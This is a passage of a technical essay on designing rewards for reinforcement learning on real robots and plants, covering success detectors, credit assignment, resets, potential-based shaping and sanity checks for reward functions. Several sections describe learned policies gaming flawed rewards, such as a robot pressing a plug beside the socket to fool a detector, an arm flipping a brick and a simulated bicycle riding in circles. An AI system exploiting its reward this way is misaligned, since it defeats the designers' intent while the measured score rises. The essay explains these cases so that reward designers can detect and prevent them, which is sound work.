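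The best existing signal comes from the task itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) rewarded a robot inserting a USB plug only when the plug made electrical contact. The learner adjusted the movements of a simple hand-written controller. When the assumed socket position was off by a millimetre, the best policy trained on contact alone succeeded in 84% of attempts, the same as one trained on detailed distances and forces. The hand-written controller by itself succeeded in 60%. But of the three connectors they tested, only the USB plug gave a contact signal they could detect automatically.

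Signals from the robot's own joints are easy to collect but can miss what happened to the object. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) includes a reward for connector insertion based only on the vertical distance to the target, which a robot can compute from its joint angles. This distance shows how low the gripper is, but not whether the connector is in the socket. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) tested a success check based on joint data in two simulated tasks. Of the 500 peg insertions that the check passed, 159 had actually failed, as had 238 of the 500 cube handovers it passed. Bedi had disturbed the objects to provoke failures, so normal rates may be lower. A detector trained on joint velocities caught 65% of the false successes in the peg task, while one that used three measurements from the final camera image caught 94%. On a real robot, sensor noise would probably hide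 much of the joint signal.

When no sensor can measure the reward, the designer can write a vision program for the task. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, did this for a robot that lays a cloth over a frame. The program outlines the cloth with SAM 3, an image-segmentation model, and requires an overlap above 0.85. The designer has to rewrite and retest such a program for a different task, and perhaps for different lighting.

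For their other two real tasks, plugging in a phone charger and hanging up a packet of snacks, Zhao and colleagues had an operator press a button when the robot finished. This needs no perception software, but someone has to watch every attempt, and 500 attempts at 45 seconds each take more than six hours. The button added little work in these experiments because the operator was already there to correct the robot's movements. Newer systems try to relieve the operator. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) uses trained success classifiers, and *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses vision-language models.

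### When the detector is wrong

Suppose 5% of a robot's attempts succeed. The detector catches every success but also passes 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail, and the detector passes about 47.5 of the failures. Nearly half of the rewarded attempts are therefore failures. The proportion changes greatly with the robot's skill:

| Attempts that succeed | Real successes per 1,000 | Failures passed per 1,000 | Share of rewarded attempts that failed |
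| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |

A designer who tests the detector on a skilled operator's demonstrations will hardly notice the problem, because there are few failures to pass.

If the false passes were random, they would slow learning without misdirecting it. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ would earn an average of $p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.95p$ per attempt, which still rises with $p$. Usually, though, particular kinds of failure trigger the detector. Schoettler and colleagues saw this on a real robot with a different reward, which measured how closely the camera image matched a picture of the inserted plug. The robot sometimes learned to move the plug down in front of or behind the socket, which brought the image closer to the picture.

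The numbers above show how this can take over. Suppose that in half of its attempts the robot aims at the socket, and succeeds one time in ten. In 9.5% it presses down beside the socket, which never works but triggers the detector half the time. The remaining attempts earn nothing. Overall, 5% of attempts succeed and the detector passes 5% of failures, as before. After each round, the learner copies its rewarded attempts in proportion to how often they occurred:

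| Round | Aims at socket | Presses beside it | Success rate according to the detector | Real success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 9.5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 29% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 43% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 96% | 48% | 0.4% |

By the fourth round the measured success rate has risen nearly fivefold and the robot has almost stopped inserting plugs.

This example assumes that the robot never gets better at aiming. A real learner may get better at the task and at fooling the detector at the same time. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this for a drawer task in simulation, where the starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. Both rates rose in all five training runs that used a flawed visual reward. In five runs that used the simulator's true measure instead, success rose at least as much and the wrong-object rate did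 not change. A rising success rate therefore doesn't prove that the detector is sound.

A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each pass 5% of failures independently, both would pass only 0.25%, or about 2 of the 950 failures. Two cameras on the same side of the socket would not be independent.

### Which action earned the reward

A learner also has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward, a problem called credit assignment. Even a correct measurement can lead it to credit the wrong action.

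Delay is one reason a learner may credit the wrong action. Zhao and colleagues' robots act 30 times a second, so an operator who presses the button half a second late marks a moment 15 steps after the success. If the arm is already pulling back, the learner may credit the withdrawal. Delays between sensing and acting can also disrupt learning. Ibarz and colleagues found that two leading algorithms learned well in simulation without this delay but failed when the researchers increased it. Giving the policy a short history of observations and actions helped.

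In a plant, some actions take longer than others to have an effect. Luo and colleagues found that a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, while the order in which the chillers took turns affected the plant over several weeks. They did not let the learner control that order.

Scoring an attempt only at its end causes a related problem when people step in. If the robot fumbles but the attempt succeeds because a person takes over, a simple method credits the fumble for the success. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids this by applying the outcome only to the stretches that the current policy controlled.

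Drift changes the reward even when the controller's behaviour stays the same. In the cooling plants, temperature sensors drifted slowly, then jumped when someone recalibrated them. Dirt, mineral scale and corrosion also made the chillers less efficient over months or years, until a cleaning restored their efficiency at once. A policy that starts the day after a cleaning will look better than it is. Alternating two controllers day by day, as Luo and colleagues did, exposes both to roughly the same conditions.

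Hidden state is anything that affects the reward but that the learner doesn't observe. The heat stored in the 50 kg hot-water tank from the first section is an example. Cooling the tank by 10 °C releases about 0.6 kWh, so ending the day with a cooler tank lowers that day's electricity bill and raises the next day's. If the learner can't observe the stored heat, it will attribute the lower bill to whatever it did that day. The designer can add thermometers at several heights and penalize any drop in stored heat.

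Tool wear has a similar effect, and it can raise or lower the reward. Ibarz and colleagues report that worn gripper fingers cut one policy's performance by 5% in as few as 800 grasps. Schoettler and colleagues periodically replaced their USB plug because it became smoother and easier to insert with use. Without the replacements, some of the apparent learning would have come from wear. Where replacement is too expensive, giving the learner a count of uses since the last new part at least lets it take wear into account.

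### Putting the scene back

After a successful attempt, the cup is on the shelf, and the robot can't practise again until something takes it down. People often do these resets. Ibarz and colleagues describe one project in which someone carried a walking robot back whenever it reached the end of a five-metre track, and another in which someone returned a hockey puck. Both stopped after fewer than 1,000 trials because the people doing the resets developed back pain.

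Letting the robot continue without resets doesn't work well. Once it reaches the goal, staying there gives the most reward, so it gets little practice from anywhere else. Zhu and colleagues showed this with a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a target. Without resets, the object stayed close to the target during training, so the training reward didn't reveal that the finished policy did badly from new starting positions.

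Some resets need only a short script. The grasping robots worked over bins with raised sides, so a robot could open its gripper above the bin and start again. Hu and colleagues' arm lifts the humanoid when it tilts too far or pulls too hard on the ropes, so their setup needs a failure detector as well as a reward. Other resets are as hard as the task itself. For example, a robot that practises screwing on a bottle cap also has to unscrew it. A learned reset then needs its own reward, such as one for returning to a starting position, and its own way of measuring success. Cutting and welding can't be undone, so every attempt uses new material.

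Zhu and colleagues trained a second policy to disturb the scene. It took turns with the main policy and earned reward for reaching situations that were still unfamiliar, so nobody had to choose a starting position. The main reward came from a success classifier trained on example images. Training unattended, a real robot hand learned effective policies for turning a valve after 17 hours and for sliding beads after 5 hours. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in a later account of the work, *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning*, that the method is still largely limited to small workspaces and fairly simple tasks. Random disturbance is also a poor choice for equipment it could damage.

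### Tests before training

A designer can test the measuring system before any learning starts:

1. Search old readings for faults. Luo and colleagues found missing data, impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and units that didn't match those in the limits. They turned these into a checklist, which made the work much quicker at the second site.
2. Compare sensors that should agree. When only one chiller runs, its outlet temperature should match that of the shared pipe, and this comparison exposed the drift in the cooling plants.
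3. Leave the machine still and record the reward for a day and a night. Ibarz and colleagues discovered that ceiling lights had switched off automatically during part of the night, leaving images too dark to use.
4. Make one known change by hand, such as placing the cup on the shelf, and time how long the reward takes to respond.
5. Run the same scripted movement before and after a day's work. A change in its reward points to the equipment or the sensors.
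6. Run the reset many times and check where the objects end up.
7. Stage failures, especially near misses, and count how many the detector passes.

The last test may need many staged failures. To keep false passes below a tenth of rewarded attempts when 5% of attempts succeed, the detector may pass at most about 0.6% of failures. If it passes none of $n$ staged failures, its true false-pass rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so the designer needs about 500 of them. With a success rate of 20%, the detector may pass 2.8% of failures, and about 110 staged failures are enough. Starting from a better policy can therefore take less work than perfecting the detector. The grasping team collected its early data with a scripted policy and switched to the learned policy only when the learned policy succeeded at least 20% of the time, though it did this to keep a balance of good and bad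 examples.

Staged failures include only mistakes that somebody thought of. Before training, a person should also steer the robot by hand and try to earn the reward without doing the task. During training, someone should keep inspecting a random sample of the rewarded attempts, because the learner may find a trick that the tester missed.

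## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the task

The USB plug's electrical contact is easy to measure, but a robot that moves at random may never make it. The robot can't learn if every attempt gets a reward of zero, so designers add *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards for getting closer to the goal. Shaping can save days of machine time, but it can also make a useless behaviour earn more reward than completing the task.

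### How long the first success takes

If a random attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. To be 95% sure of seeing one, a designer needs about $3/p$ attempts.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. On a real arm, something also has to put the bricks back. Allowing ten seconds for that gives these averages for one robot:

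| Chance of success per random attempt | Average time to the first success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 29 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 203 days |

A designer can estimate $p$ by splitting the task into stages. For example, if random movement brings the fingers to the brick in one attempt out of 20, one approach in 50 ends in a grasp, and one grasp in 100 ends in a stack, then $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and the first success takes about 20 days. These rates are invented, but the first takes little time to measure. An hour of random movement is about 200 attempts, and if the fingers never reach the brick in that hour, the rate for that stage is probably below 1.5%.

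Popov and colleagues found the same pattern. With a reward only for a finished stack, their learner made no progress on the full task, but a sparse reward was enough when it learned the stages separately. The first successful policies appeared after about 2,000 attempts at grasping and about 1,300 attempts at stacking a brick already in the gripper. With resets, 2,000 attempts would take a real arm about ten hours.

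Sparse rewards remain a problem even with better algorithms. In one task from *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), two standard algorithms never succeeded and a third succeeded 0.02% of the time. The paper's method, which also uses a formal description of the task, succeeded 88% of the time.

### Raising the odds first

A designer can often raise $p$ without changing the reward. Popov and colleagues started each attempt partway along a trajectory from a controller that could already do the task. With a reward only for success, every run learned the full task within a million steps, or about 14 hours of movement for one arm. But just starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper didn't improve learning with this sparse reward. On real equipment, a person or an existing controller can perform the first part of the task and hand over at a random moment.

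Another option is to relabel failures. If a robot arm misses its target, the program can store a copy of the attempt with the target moved to a point that the arm did reach, which turns the failure into an example of success. *RoboBallet* (2025) reports that this worked about as well as a well-tuned shaping reward for several robots sharing a set of reaching tasks. Relabelling suits reaching because any point can serve as a target. It would probably help much less with plugging in a connector, because an attempt that misses the socket doesn't achieve an insertion anywhere else.

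*Learning by Playing* (2018) gave its learner simple side tasks, each with its own sparse reward, and kept those rewards separate from the main one. The method was efficient enough to learn from scratch on a real robot.

When training starts well, shaping may save less time than a designer expects. *Event2Reward* (2026) measured how long a real robot took to reach ten plug insertions in a row, including resets and the collection of warm-up data. It took about 45 minutes with a sparse reward and 15 with added rewards from a learned model of progress. Each figure comes from a single run. The half hour saved is useful, but the sparse reward also worked, and even experienced designers sometimes add shaping they don't need.

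### Bonuses that pay for the wrong thing

Suppose a robot stands three steps from a goal worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.99. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and charges nothing for a step back. Walking straight to the goal earns

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^2 \times 10 \approx 12.8.$$

If the robot steps forward and back for ever instead, it earns 1 on every second step:

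$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.$$

The best policy never reaches the goal because it earns more by repeating a loop that collects intermediate rewards. Raising the goal reward would fix this only above about 49, and that threshold depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.999, the loop's return is about 500, so the goal reward would have to be much larger.

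In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point and collected the reward on part of every lap.

The reward for the Lego task had a different mistake. Popov and colleagues gave a reward of 0.125 per step for having the fingers at the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for a finished stack. They assumed that a brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. In one version, though, the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) identify in *Specification gaming* as the bottom face. Turning the brick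 upside down lifts the bottom face, so the arm flipped the brick and never stacked it.

Another version of the reward led the arm to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. With yet another, the arm kept hold of the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward by letting go before it received the stacking reward.

With the stage rewards alone, Popov and colleagues' arm learned to grasp but got no further. When they added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as that brick approached the second, the arm learned the full task in under 10 million steps, or less than ten hours on 16 robots, not counting resets. Holding a brick gave between 0.25 and 0.5 per step, depending on how close it was to its place, and a finished stack still gave 1, so the arm did better by finishing than by continuing to hold the brick. They needed several attempts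 to find this reward, though, and on real robots each attempt could have taken up to ten hours on all 16.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a bonus that doesn't change the best policy. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this to the reward whenever the system moves from $s$ to $s'$:

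$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A move to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and the move back costs about as much. Over a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task runs forever with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

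In the loop example, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. A step from three away to two away now earns $0.99 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.02$, and the step back costs 0.97. The totals are:

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With the +1 bonus | With the potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 3.0 |
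| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The last column is the first column plus 3. Walking to the goal earns almost exactly the same reward under both bonuses, but going around the loop no longer yields a net gain.

Klassen (2016) goes through the proof of the theorem one action at a time in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Shaping changes this return to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, the best action remains the best. Shaping also subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the returns of any other policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

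The cancellation works for any physics, so a designer without a simulator gets the same guarantee as one with a perfect simulator. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form, apart from rescaling the whole reward, makes a worse policy look best in some systems. This is a good reason to use a potential unless the designer knows the system well enough to rule those systems out.

### Where an attempt ends

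Attempts on real equipment end, so the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two states where an attempt can stop. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering the first adds 990 to the shaped return and entering the second adds about 110, so the learner is likely to prefer the first even though it gives no reward. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops.

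The final potential should also be set to zero when an attempt ends because time ran out, a case that is easy to overlook. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for moving a cup 50 cm to a target on a shelf, with no discounting and a potential equal to minus the cup's distance from the target in centimetres. One policy holds the cup 1 cm from the target until the time limit. A second policy tries to put the cup down, succeeds half the time and otherwise drops it on the floor, 100 cm from the target. The second policy is better at the task, with an average reward of 5 against 0. If the final potential is kept, the first policy gets a shaped return of $50 - 1 = 49$, while the second gets 60 when it succeeds and −50 when it fails, an average of 5. Setting the final potential to zero gives the first policy 50 and the second an average of 55, which ranks them correctly.

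The last step of an attempt that ends with the cup on the floor then gives a reward of 100, which only returns what the learner lost when the cup fell. The learner should be able to observe the time remaining, or this reward will seem to arrive at random. Some algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and add their own estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With those algorithms, the reasoning for endless tasks applies, and the final state keeps its ordinary potential.

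A neural network that learns the potential from data won't automatically produce the required zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the designer has to impose it.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if the final potential is zero and the task gives a reward only at the goal, all attempts from the same start that miss the goal have the same return. In the cup example, that return is 50 whether the cup ends up on the floor or a centimetre from the shelf. Such shaping gives no guidance to an algorithm that judges attempts only by their totals, though it still guides algorithms that learn from individual steps. The paper suggests that a designer may sometimes want to give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the task unchanged in exchange for faster learning.

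The potential that the program adds at one step must also be the same number it subtracts at the next. If the program takes one camera reading per step and uses it for both terms, the reading cancels even if it is noisy. If it measures the distance separately for each term, or updates a learned potential between the two, the errors stay in the total.

### A head start for the learner's estimates

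Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ and correct it after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for such algorithms, potential shaping does the same thing as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting estimates. The proof rests on the size of the correction in Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind:

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

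The left side is the correction for a learner that receives the shaping reward. The right side is the correction for a learner that receives no shaping reward but whose estimates are all higher by the potential $\Phi$. The two corrections are equal, so if the second learner's estimates start higher by $\Phi$, they stay higher by $\Phi$. This difference is the same for every action in a given state. Nearly all algorithms choose among the actions in a state by comparing their estimated values, so both learners behave alike.

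This explains how shaping helps before the first success. Suppose the robot on the line starts with estimates equal to minus its distance from the goal and replaces an estimate completely after each try. Three steps away, every action starts at −3. A step forward raises the estimate for "forward" to $0.99 \times (-2) = -1.98$, and a step back lowers the estimate for "back" to −3.96, so trying each action once is enough to show the robot which way to go. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the robot reaches the goal by chance.

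The equivalence also shows the limits of shaping. A potential acts as an initial estimate of value, which the learner overwrites with data. Wiewiora warns that if this estimate is too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Estimates that start too high avoid this in predictable environments, because whenever an action turns out worse than estimated, the learner switches to something it hasn't tried.

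*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even with a perfect potential, the speed of learning depended on the learner's starting estimates. It used the true best return from each state as the potential, on a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, the right action has a shaped value of exactly zero, so a learner that starts all its estimates at zero can't tell the right action from one it has never tried. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solved the problem.

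For a small table of states, a designer can set the starting estimates directly and skip the shaping. Setting them in a neural network is harder, so shaping is usually the practical choice for robots. With a network, the two methods are also no longer exactly equivalent, because each correction changes the estimates for many states at once.

### The best policy and the policy by evening

Without a simulator, the theorem's most important limitation is that it applies only to the best policy. A designer with one robot and one day to train it gets whatever policy the learner has reached by the end of the day, and two rewards with the same best policy can produce very different policies in that time.

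*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) compared several ways of using dense hand-written rewards, which it calls heuristics. Of its 29 tasks, 9 used legged robots, small aircraft, arms and hands, and 20 used a pair of robot hands. Each task had a plain task reward, such as 1 for reaching the goal, and a heuristic that experts had already tuned. In the scores below, 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the heuristic alone. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs, so the heuristic scores slightly less than 1.

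| Training reward | Score on the task |
| --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Task reward with the heuristic as a potential | 0.02 |
| Heuristic only | 0.98 |
| Task reward plus heuristic, equally weighted | 0.84 |
| HEPO, their own method | 1.13 |

Potential shaping came last, although it was the only way of using the heuristic here that guarantees the correct optimal policy. In a 2024 conference version of the work, Lee and colleagues conclude that such guarantees hold with infinite data but often don't help when data are limited.

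Lee and colleagues used each heuristic reward directly as the potential, so their experiment is good evidence against converting an existing dense reward automatically, but weak evidence against a potential designed for the purpose. A potential should measure how much of the task is done, whereas many heuristics measure how well the robot is moving at the moment. For example, one of the heuristics rewards a four-legged robot for walking at a commanded speed. A simplified version gives 1 for each time step of correct walking and 0 for standing. Used as a potential with a discount factor of 0.99, it gives 0.99 when the robot starts walking and subtracts 0.01 at each later step, so the discounted total is zero if the robot keeps walking.

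HEPO, short for Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization, replaces the guarantee with a more modest aim. The policy should do at least as well on the task as a policy trained on the heuristic alone. If $J$ is the return from the task reward, $H$ the return from the heuristic and $\pi_H$ the heuristic-only policy, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H).$$

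The algorithm trains the main policy and $\pi_H$ at the same time. In each round, each policy collects half of the trajectories and both learn from all of them, so training $\pi_H$ requires no extra data. The main policy's reward is $(1+\alpha)\,r + h$, where $r$ is the task reward, $h$ is the heuristic and $\alpha$ is a multiplier like those in constrained learning. The multiplier rises when the main policy does worse on the task than $\pi_H$ and falls when it does better.

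When runs were compared at random, HEPO beat the heuristic-only policy 62% of the time. The advantage was larger with worse rewards. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to write a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Training on the students' rewards directly gave a score of 0.44, while HEPO gave 0.94, close to the score with the experts' reward. One student set the penalty on movement to 1 where the experts used 7.5, and with that reward ordinary training scored 0.30 and HEPO 1.68. But two students gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and every method scored zero with those rewards.

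Lee and colleagues ran all of these tests only in simulation. HEPO has no guarantee of finding the best policy, and on real equipment it would spend half of the machine time on a policy that optimizes only the heuristic, including any flaw in it. If the task reward were sparse, both policies would have a task return of zero until one of them succeeded. Until then, the algorithm would have no basis for adjusting $\alpha$, and learning would depend entirely on the heuristic.

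### Finding a potential without a model

The ideal potential for a state is the best return the system can get from there. In the example with a goal worth 10, this is 9.8 three steps away, 9.9 two steps away and 10 one step away. Every step forward then has a shaped reward of zero and every step back has a shaped reward of about −0.2, so the learner can choose well by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows these values before solving the task, but a rough estimate is often available.

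Distance to the goal is the simplest potential to use. Ng and colleagues tested it on a grid where each step cost 1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the remaining cost as the distance divided by 0.8. For a second task, with flags to collect in order, they used the share of the course remaining. The same approach works for a machine that goes through stages. If a bottling station takes 20 seconds for four equal stages and each second costs 1, each finished stage raises the potential by 5. Measuring distance requires a sensor, and Popov and colleagues note that a real version of their task would need extra equipment to locate the bricks.

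If the plant already has a controller, its operating records are a better source for the potential. For each recorded hour at a heating plant, the designer can add up the costs over the following day, then average these totals by storage tank temperature. If the following day cost €300 on average when the tank was at 70 °C and €340 when it was at 55 °C, the potential should be 40 higher at 70 °C. This estimates the value of each state under the existing controller, which is usually close enough to be useful.

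Such averages can mislead when operators act on something that the records don't show. If operators heat the tank before cold nights, a hot tank will precede expensive days, and the potential will wrongly rank a hot tank below a cold one. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) addresses this problem. Comparing only days with similar weather removes some of the error.

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also builds values from recorded data, but relies on them more heavily. The learner plans over a shorter horizon and uses these values to estimate the rewards beyond it. This reduces noise but introduces bias if the values are wrong. Lee and colleagues included the method in their comparison, with a result of 0.70, but they gave it the benchmark heuristics instead of values from recorded data.

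If there are no records, a person can demonstrate the task. The designer numbers the recorded states from start to finish, and the potential of a new state is the number of the recorded state it most resembles. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns a formula for the potential from a few demonstrations on real robots and proves that using it leaves the best policy unchanged. Potentials can also come from image-based models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses another kind of image-based model and cautions that the theorem doesn't cover a potential computed from only part of the state.

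### When the potential points the wrong way

An error in a potential is less serious than an error in the reward, because enough data will correct its effect. On a real machine, it still matters how much data that takes and how the machine behaves while it learns.

The size of the potential doesn't change the best policy, but it affects how long the learner takes to correct its estimates. Suppose each visit removes a tenth of the error in an estimate. An estimate that is off by 20 takes 7 visits to come within 10 of the true value, while one that is off by 1,000 takes 44. The designer should keep the potential on the same scale as the task reward, and make it smaller where there is doubt.

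The direction in which the potential steers the robot matters more. If the shelf has a raised edge and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the cup's place, the robot has to lift the cup over the edge, but lifting first moves the cup further away and earns a negative shaping reward. Pushing the cup against the edge keeps it as close as it can get without lifting. The best policy still lifts the cup, but before the robot discovers this, it may push against the edge in thousands of attempts, and it will try lifting less often than a robot that moves at random. The shaping then delays the first success, and the pushing may also bend the robot's fingers. A better potential is minus the distance along a path that clears the edge.

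High potentials for untested states make the learner explore thoroughly, since it has to visit each promising state to find out that it is worthless. This is risky on a plant, where some of those states are an overheated boiler or an empty tank. Giving such states a low potential discourages early visits without changing the best policy. It can't forbid them, though, because the shaping returns every deduction by the end of the attempt, so a deduction of 50 for a collision leaves the total reward unchanged. If the owner wants the finished policy to avoid collisions, the penalty has to be in the task reward. If even one collision is too many, the designer needs a filter like the one in the cooling trials.

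## Checking a reward function on recorded behaviour before it runs

After choosing the terms, the sensors and any shaping, a designer can test the reward before any training and without a simulator. The designer takes trajectories that people can rank, calculates the return of each one, and checks whether ranking them by return gives the same order. The trajectories can be recordings of the existing controller or of a person doing the task. They can also be imaginary, because a description such as "drives halfway, then crashes" is often enough to calculate a return.

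The arithmetic is easy when the reward is a weighted sum. Suppose a heating plant used €300 of fuel and switched on 2 times one day, then used €290 of fuel and switched on 9 times another day, and the owner prefers the first day. The reward ranks the days the same way only if the penalty for seven extra switch-ons is more than €10, so the weight on each switch-on must be above €1.43. Each ranked pair narrows the weights in this way, and new weights can be tried on old records without running the plant.

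### Eight checks in working order

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. They applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. A designer could go through the checks in this order:

1. Write out the whole problem: the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Only one of the ten publications gave all of these.
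2. Look for missing outcomes. A reward that leaves out passengers' comfort treats a smooth ride and a violent one as equally good.
3. Look for outcomes that count twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car.
4. Separate shaping from the task reward. A term that rewards a way of behaving, instead of a result, is shaping, and it needs a guarantee like the one for potentials.
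5. Compare trajectories that everybody would rank the same way.
6. Work out how much risk the reward accepts, and ask whether people would accept it too.
7. Look for loopholes. Take a trajectory with unwanted behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compare the returns. If the unwanted version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.
8. Go back over any changes made during tuning. A change that only helped one learning algorithm belongs in the shaping, yet all eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward itself by trial and error.

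Knox and colleagues treat unsafe shaping, wrong rankings, the wrong level of risk and loopholes as definite faults. The other four checks only give warnings.

Writing out the problem can be enough to expose a fault. A penalty of 0.1 per step comes to 1 per second with 100-millisecond steps, but only 0.25 per second with 400-millisecond steps. The discount factor also means little until the designer converts it into seconds, as Knox recommends in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. With 100-millisecond steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for only 10% of its value, and a crash one minute away counts for about 0.2% of its penalty.

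Reward functions often omit relevant outcomes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine driving publications whose rewards leave out comfort. Counting the same outcome twice is harder to spot. For example, the Darmstadt heating reward penalises switch-ons and short running times, which both partly measure wear. This may be deliberate, but the designer should know about it before setting either weight.

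Of the 19 driving publications, 13 used shaping. Some rewarded overtaking or staying near the centre of the lane, and one penalised lane changes. That penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the 13, Knox and colleagues studied eight in detail, and none of those separated its shaping from the task reward or gave a reason to think the shaping was safe. One team did notice that its racing car kept to the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged, even where another line was faster.

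### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To check whether reward functions rank behaviour as people do, Knox and colleagues imagined a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

One of the seven is the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 if the car leaves its lane completely and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a route of 1 km, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h therefore earns

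$$500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501,$$

while a parked car earns 0. The designer can find this fault with a pocket calculator.

A successful drive earns 1,003 under the same reward, so the best policy still arrives safely if it can. The wrong ranking matters when a safe arrival is uncertain or impossible. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of an obstacle blocking the road, where the penalty for a long wait can exceed the penalty for a collision.

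The count of seven depends on Knox and colleagues' choice to calculate returns without discounting, although nearly all the publications used discounting in training. It also includes one reward for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. Still, the other six were for ordinary driving, and the margins were mostly in the hundreds or thousands.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. To find out how many, the designer compares staying parked with a gamble. Let $G$ be the return of a trajectory and $p$ the probability that a drive succeeds. The *indifference point* is the value of $p$ at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

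$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

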